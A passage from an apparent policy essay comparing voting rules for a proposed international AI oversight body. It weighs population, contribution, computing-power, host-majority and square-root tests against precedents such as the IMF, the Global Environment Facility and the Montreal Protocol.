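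That veto has helped keep the United States in the Fund for eight decades, but it slows reform. In 2010 members agreed to double the Fund's permanent resources and give emerging economies a larger share of the votes. The Obama administration supported the package, but the other members had to wait five years for Congress to approve it, in December 2015. Such a delay would be much more serious for a limit on AI training, because the same limit allows more capable systems each year as methods improve.

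China took a similar approach when it founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. Major decisions there need the support of two-thirds of the members, holding three-quarters of the votes. China has about 26% of the votes, so it can block these decisions alone. Each of the two leading AI powers has helped design a bank with a double majority, and each made sure the second test measured something it had plenty of. Neither chose population, although that would have suited China quite well.

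### What broad consent could add

The best reply is that a body needs more than the consent of its two strongest members. Chips pass through many countries, whose governments have to inspect shipments, share records and prosecute smugglers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Malaysia has less than half a percent of the world's people and would hardly matter in a population test, but chip controls would be much less effective without its cooperation.

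Governments may cooperate more willingly with rules that they helped to make. Forethought associates unanimity with high compliance, though this link may be partly misleading, since a rule that every member accepts usually requires little of them. The delegates in the survey it describes thought organisations were more legitimate when members deliberated instead of simply bargaining, but they also thought consensus rules made organisations worse at solving problems. Still, *What Consensus?* (Gould 2016), which coded the decision rules of 219 international organisations, found a widespread and abrupt increase in the use of consensus.

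A double majority might win some of this goodwill without requiring everyone to agree. An order to halt an American training run would be harder to dismiss if it came from 120 governments representing 70% of the world's people than if it came from China alone. Those governments could also back the order with sanctions or refuse to supply chipmaking equipment. But these measures would cost the countries that used them, and the vote would not oblige any country to use them unless the treaty required it.

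The order would not have that effect on a government that had rejected the body from the start, and the United States is currently such a government. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his government rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. American federal policy moved towards deregulation that year, according to Stanford HAI. American votes at the UN in 2026 were consistent with this position.

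Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for developers to slow down, but he thinks the more ambitious forms of global agreement are unlikely. He also says the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can go. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who report his view, reply that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other's inspectors into their missile sites. That agreement had no voting body that could overrule either side. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement on the same model, with a veto each for the United States and China, and they concede that the political will for even this does not yet exist.

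China has repeatedly called for global governance of AI and has founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, in which two-thirds of the members voting can overrule it. China gave up less control than this voting rule suggests, because the organisation has no power over training runs.

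## Would another second test work better than population?

The founders of an AI body could keep the states test but replace the population test with a measure of money or computing power, separate majorities in different groups of countries, or a population count that gives populous countries less of an advantage.

Suppose again that all 193 UN members join and that a proposal needs the support of at least 97. Unless stated otherwise, the second test requires the supporting states to hold more than half of whatever it measures. The 97 least populous states can block a proposal in every version, because without them at most 96 states can support it. Changing the second test affects who else can block a proposal and which partners a group needs to pass one.

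### Contributions

The Global Environment Facility, a fund for environmental projects in developing countries, began in 1991 as a donor-controlled World Bank pilot. When governments restructured it in 1994, the recipients wanted one vote per country and objected to the World Bank's system of basing votes on money, as Marcoux, Peeters and Tierney recount in *Principles or Principals?* (2011). One option negotiators discussed in Abidjan was a donor veto in funding disputes, according to Down To Earth's *Caught in legal limbo*.

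The Global Environment Facility uses a double majority when its Council cannot reach consensus. Any member can then demand a vote, and a decision needs the support of 60% of the participating countries, which must together have made 60% of all contributions since the fund began. The Facility kept this rule when it revised its founding document (Global Environment Facility, 2023).

The fund has 186 members, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 15–19 December 2025* (2025), so a decision needs the support of at least 112 countries, and 75 can block it. Donors that have made more than 40% of the contributions can also block it. The United States pledged 12.2% of the total up to 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Global Environment Facility (GEF)*, so it would need several other large donors to join it.

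As of 2011, the Council had never held a vote, though it once came "to the brink" of one over a new system for allocating money, Marcoux and colleagues report. The fund still described its decisions as consensual in *70th GEF Council Meeting* (2025). Even without a vote, the threat of a block may affect which projects reach the Council, because staff know that either donors or recipients could stop a project, and they can drop it before it gets there.

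But donors also have power through the talks they hold every four years, where they negotiate how much to pay in and set priorities. In 2003 they wanted a unit that would rate recipients on their likely ability to carry out projects. The recipients and a few sympathetic donors could have blocked it, but they gave way to pressure from the United States and its allies. For *Governance of the GEF*, Pérez del Castillo (2009) interviewed nearly all the Council's members, along with other officials, and 74% of respondents thought the donors' talks largely determined the fund's priorities.

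Marcoux and colleagues expected the 1994 reform to shift money away from the World Bank and towards the local projects that recipients tended to prefer, such as clean water and sewerage. In an early draft of their research, they found no dramatic change. The reform let recipients block decisions but gave them no power to make donors fund other projects.

An AI oversight body would mostly make rules, so it would need far less money than an environmental fund. If votes were based on voluntary contributions, governments could therefore buy them very cheaply. If the other members had given $1 billion in total, a government could acquire a blocking share under the 60% rule by contributing just over $667 million. AI companies commit hundreds of times as much to computing, and one of them might be willing to help its government pay.

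Fixed dues would solve that problem. On the UN's scale for its regular budget in 2025 to 2027, the United States pays 22%, China 20% and India about 1%. The United States and its 32 partners (the EU's 27 members, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia) together pay about 62%, so no proposal could pass if all of them opposed it. They could pass their own proposal by recruiting another 64 states. If they chose the least populous ones, the coalition would have less than 15% of the world's people, and China and India could not block the proposal.

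A contributions test protects rich countries in the way a population test protects populous ones. It is easiest to justify for votes on how to spend the contributors' money. But a dangerous model could harm people in countries that pay almost nothing, and their governments would have little reason to accept having less say because they pay less.

### Computing power

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, originally based its second voting test on the activity it regulated. Tightening the limits on a listed chemical needed the support of two-thirds of the countries voting, and those countries had to account for at least half of the members' consumption of the controlled chemicals. Such a vote still binds all members, including those that voted against, which makes the treaty a close precedent for an AI body that lowers a training threshold.

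The original text of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* also scheduled a cut in consumption to half the 1986 level. The cut would apply unless two-thirds of the countries voting, accounting for two-thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise. Cancelling the cut was therefore harder than tightening the limits further.

An AI body could weight votes by computing power in the same way. With its 72% share, the United States could block any proposal or meet the second test alone, so it would need only 96 other states to pass a proposal. All other countries together, including China and India, would have 28%, which is too little to pass a proposal or to block one under this test.

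The proposal for the UN's scientific panel on AI would have failed a test based on computing power, because the United States voted against it and the many countries that supported it had at most 28% of the computing power.

The Lisbon rule's four-state minimum would weaken the American veto only slightly. The United States would need three other states of any size to block a proposal, and it has enough allies to find them on almost any subject.

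The case for this test is that a decision is more likely to take effect if the countries that have to carry it out agree to it. The test would also give governments a reason to declare their chips. China, for example, could gain votes for chips smuggled past American export controls only by admitting that it had them. Inspectors would then need to check that governments had all the chips they claimed, but that is probably easier than finding hidden chips.

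The test rewards members for building more of what the body is meant to control. If every other country stopped buying chips, China could raise its share from 10% to 35% by expanding its stock nearly fivefold. A country that obeyed an order to shut down data centres would lose votes to those that kept theirs running.

Fixing the shares as of a set date would remove that incentive, but countries would rush to build before the date, and afterwards the American advantage would be permanent. A cap on any one member's share, like the one Intelsat adopted, would do more to limit the United States. With a cap of 34%, and the rest divided among other members in proportion to their computing power, China would have nearly 24% of the votes. The United States could no longer block a decision alone, even at a 65% threshold, though it would need only one partner with a modest share. The United States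 would have little apparent reason to prefer this to staying outside.

The founders would also have to decide whose computing power to count when an American company owns a data centre in Malaysia. Counting by owner would give the votes to the United States, while counting by location would give them to Malaysia, whose government could send inspectors or cut off the electricity. If votes depended on location, American companies could give them to friendly governments by choosing where to build.

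### Separate majorities for different countries

The Montreal Protocol's members abandoned the consumption test after three years. UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* replaced it with two majorities, one among the developing countries that qualified for special treatment and one among the other members. Under the current text from Japan's trade ministry, METI, a decision still needs two-thirds of all the countries voting, and members may vote only after exhausting efforts to reach consensus.

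Developing countries make up about three-quarters of the members, so without the separate majorities they could now tighten the limits against the wishes of every rich country. The 1987 rule protected the largest consumers of the chemicals but gave small rich countries little protection. The 1990 rule gives each rich country an equal vote within its group, regardless of how much it consumes.

The members have used this procedure repeatedly. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists changes agreed in London, Copenhagen, Vienna and Montreal during the 1990s. The voting rule only partly explains this record. The London Amendment also set up a fund to help developing countries comply and let them delay the cuts for ten years. Members had to stop importing the listed chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and later to stop exporting to them. China and India had stayed out of the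 original agreement but joined within two years of the London meeting, probably more because of the fund than the voting rule.

An AI version could divide members into those that host frontier developers and those that do not. To pass, a decision would need the support of two-thirds of all members voting, a majority of the hosts and a majority of the others.

With so few hosts, the last of these tests would be redundant. If all 193 states voted, a two-thirds majority would require 129 votes. With seven hosts, at least 122 of those votes would have to come from the other 186 states. The overall vote already protects states without frontier developers, because any 65 states can block a decision.

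The result would depend mostly on how many countries qualified as hosts:

| Hosts | Votes needed among the hosts | Hosts needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 |

American and Chinese developers account for nearly all the computing used to train notable models, so a strict definition might include only those two countries. Each would then have a veto, as in the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, but a decision would also need the support of most other governments. The vetoes might persuade both countries to join, but they would also let either country protect its own developers.

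A looser definition would remove the vetoes but favour the American side. Suppose the hosts were the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and Canada. The United States could win a majority with any three of its five allies, while China could block a proposal only if three others joined it. China would therefore want a short list of hosts, and so might the United States if it cared more about having a veto than about outvoting China. India would have no special protection on either list.

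The Montreal Protocol defined its groups with a threshold, giving special terms to developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of certain chemicals per person each year. An AI treaty could similarly count a country as a host if somebody had trained a model there above a set size in the past three years. But a rich government could then qualify by paying for a training run. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 29,000 chips like those in the first section's example, running for a hundred days. The threshold would therefore encourage some extra training, though less than a computing test would, because a country gains nothing from building more once it qualifies.

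Some organisations both group their members and weight their votes. Forethought notes that international commodity organisations weight votes by imports or exports and divide members into separate blocs. The Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency, part of the World Bank Group, uses extra votes to give developed and developing countries equal totals. Weighting votes by computing capacity within the group of hosts would let the United States outvote all the other hosts combined, so equal votes seem better in that group.

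### Square-root weights

Population could also remain the basis of the second test but count for less. Lionel Penrose, who warned in 1946 against votes in proportion to population, calculated that each country's weight would need to be proportional to the square root of its population for all citizens to have equal influence.

The argument starts with a national vote and two assumptions: the government follows the majority of its citizens, and each citizen is equally likely to be for or against a proposal, independently of everyone else. One citizen decides the result only if all the others are evenly split. With five voters, the other four split two against two in 6 of the 16 possible cases, or 37.5%. With 101 voters the chance is about 8%, and with 10,001 it is about 0.8%. Multiplying the number of voters by 100 divides the chance by about 10. For a large population *n*, the chance is about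 0.8/√*n*, as Leech and Aziz show in *The Double Majority Voting Rule of the EU Reform Treaty*.

A citizen's influence on the international body is the chance that their vote decides the national vote, multiplied by the chance that their country's vote decides the outcome in the body. For citizens of every country to have equal influence, a country's chance of deciding the outcome must be proportional to the square root of its population.

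India can be compared with a state one hundredth its size, which is roughly the size of Rwanda:

| | India | The smaller state |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 1,477 million | 14.8 million |
| One citizen's chance of deciding the national vote | 1 in 48,000 | 1 in 4,800 |
| Square root of population | 38,400 | 3,840 |

An Indian citizen is a tenth as likely to decide a national vote as a citizen of a state with a hundredth of India's population, so India needs ten times that state's influence in the international body for citizens of both countries to have equal influence. Giving India a hundred times the influence, in proportion to its population, would give each Indian ten times as much as a citizen of the smaller state, while giving both countries equal influence would give each Indian a tenth as much.

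A country's share of the votes is not always the same as its chance of deciding the outcome, so the threshold also matters. Wojciech Słomczyński and Karol Życzkowski of the Jagiellonian University in Kraków proposed one that brings the two very close together. In what became known as the Jagiellonian Compromise, each country's weight *w* is the square root of its population, and the quota *q* that a proposal must reach is:

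*q* = ½ (Σ*w* + √Σ*w*²)

Since each *w*² is a country's population, Σ*w*² is the total population. For the 193 UN members, the weights add up to about 830,000 and the square root of the total population is about 91,000. The quota is half the sum of these two figures, about 460,000, which is 55.5% of the votes. The quota is 61.6% for the EU, using 2006 populations from Felsenthal and Machover.

The quota percentage falls as membership grows, whereas the EU's Lisbon thresholds are fixed. If every government tossed a coin, the votes in favour would average ½Σ*w*, with a standard deviation of ½√Σ*w*². The quota is therefore one standard deviation above the average, and about 16% of proposals would pass whether the body had 27 members or 193. With the same random voting, copying the Lisbon thresholds would reduce the share that passes from 13% in the EU to about 2% worldwide.

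The Jagiellonian Compromise, a form of square-root voting, was meant to replace both tests of the double majority. Leech and Aziz found that it would give EU citizens almost equal influence. Under the Lisbon rule with 27 members including Britain, a Belgian had only about two-thirds as much influence as a German, while a Maltese citizen had nearly twice as much. The population test helps the largest countries and the states test helps the smallest, so mid-sized countries lose out. Poland's government pressed for square-root voting in 2007, but the other governments kept the double majority.

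In a worldwide body, square-root weights would cut the combined share of India and China from 35% to about 9%. The share of the United States and its partners would rise from 13% to 18%, because the group includes many medium-sized countries, and that of the 97 least populous states would rise from 3.5% to 17%. None of these groups could block a proposal on the square-root test. Blocking would take roughly the 30 most populous countries, compared with seven under a simple population test. Keeping the states test as well would lower the share of proposals that pass when each country votes by coin toss from 16% to about 14%, and would let the 97 least populous states block proposals again.

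Penrose's result depends on citizens making up their minds independently, and they do not. People in one country watch the same news, follow the same parties and worry about the same neighbours. Suppose the national mood made every level of support, from nobody to everybody, equally likely. The number of yes votes among the other *n* − 1 citizens would then be equally likely to be anything from 0 to *n* − 1, so one citizen would have only a 1 in *n* chance of deciding the result. For an Indian, this is 1 in 1.5 billion instead of 1 in 48,000. To give its citizens the same say as Indians, a state with one hundredth of India's population would then need one hundredth of India's influence, which means influence proportional to population.

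Petróczy and Csató compare voting power in the EU with population rather than its square root, citing a model by Sascha Kurz and colleagues in which opinions are correlated within countries but independent between them. In that model, citizens have equal influence only if each country's influence is proportional to its population.

Real opinion probably lies between the two assumptions, but even a modest shared leaning has a large effect in a country of a billion people, because random differences between individuals almost cancel out. I think square-root weights are easier to defend as a compromise between counting states and counting people than as a way to give individuals equal influence, since few governments would hold a national vote on a training run and some do not hold competitive elections at all.

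### Three tests at once

Richard Hudson, an American peace campaigner, suggested making some UN General Assembly resolutions binding if they passed three tests. Under his "Binding Triad", the states in favour would have to make up enough of the UN's membership, contain enough of the world's population and pay enough of the UN's budget. The usual version sets all three thresholds at two-thirds. The UN has not adopted the proposal.

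The appeal is that small, populous and rich countries would all have to be represented in any winning coalition. The cost is that each added test gives opponents another way to block. If every government tossed a coin and each threshold were just over half, the results would be roughly these:

| Tests | Proposals that pass | Votes in which the default applies |
|---|---|---|
| States | 50% | 0% |
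| States and population | 30% | 40% |
| States, population and contributions | 22% | 56% |

Adding a contributions test blocks fewer additional decisions than adding the population test did, because China is large on both measures and its vote often decides both tests the same way. But the third test could still block decisions that most governments wanted. The Assembly's 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear weapons systems would have failed the contributions test even at a threshold of half, because the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China, none of which voted for it, pay about 52% of the regular budget.

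Blocking would be easier still with thresholds of two-thirds. Any 65 states could block, and the 65 smallest have about 1% of the world's people. India and China could block together on population, since they have just over a third of the world's people and Hudson's rule has no four-state minimum. The United States could block on contributions with Japan and Germany. With 22% of contributions, it could block alone only if the threshold were above 78%, so even three tests would not give it the individual veto that Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand.

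### Comparing the tests

The next table gives each group's share under the different measures. Fifteen small EU members belong to both the first group and the last.

| Measure | United States and 32 partners | China and India | 97 least populous states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 13% | 35% | 3.5% |
| UN contributions | 62% | 21% | About 7% |
| Computing power | At least 72% | Between 10% and 28% | Less than 18% |
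| Square root of population | 18% | 9% | 17% |

Square-root weights do the most to stop a few large states from blocking decisions, but they offer the United States and China almost nothing for joining. A computing test offers the United States a great deal and restrains it very little. Separate majorities seem the most promising for changing a general training limit, since the hosts would have to consent as a group and the Montreal Protocol has a working version of the rule. They would work much less well for an order against a particular host, especially if there are only two hosts and the suspected one can vote.

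| Second test | What it prevents | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Rich countries passing proposals with only small states' help | The seven most populous states can block |
| Contributions | Any decision that the United States and its partners all oppose | They can pass proposals with 64 small states, against states with 85% of the people |
| Computing power | Any decision that the United States opposes | The United States can pass proposals with any 96 other states |
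| Majority of two hosts, with two-thirds of all states | Any decision that the United States or China opposes | Either can protect its own developers, and any 65 states can block |
| Majority of seven hosts, with two-thirds of all states | A single host blocking alone | Four hosts or any 65 states can block |
| Square root of population, with the Jagiellonian quota | A few very populous states blocking | Other states can overrule the United States, China and India together |
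| Population and contributions | Decisions without broad support by number, people and money | Populous states, rich states and small states can each block |
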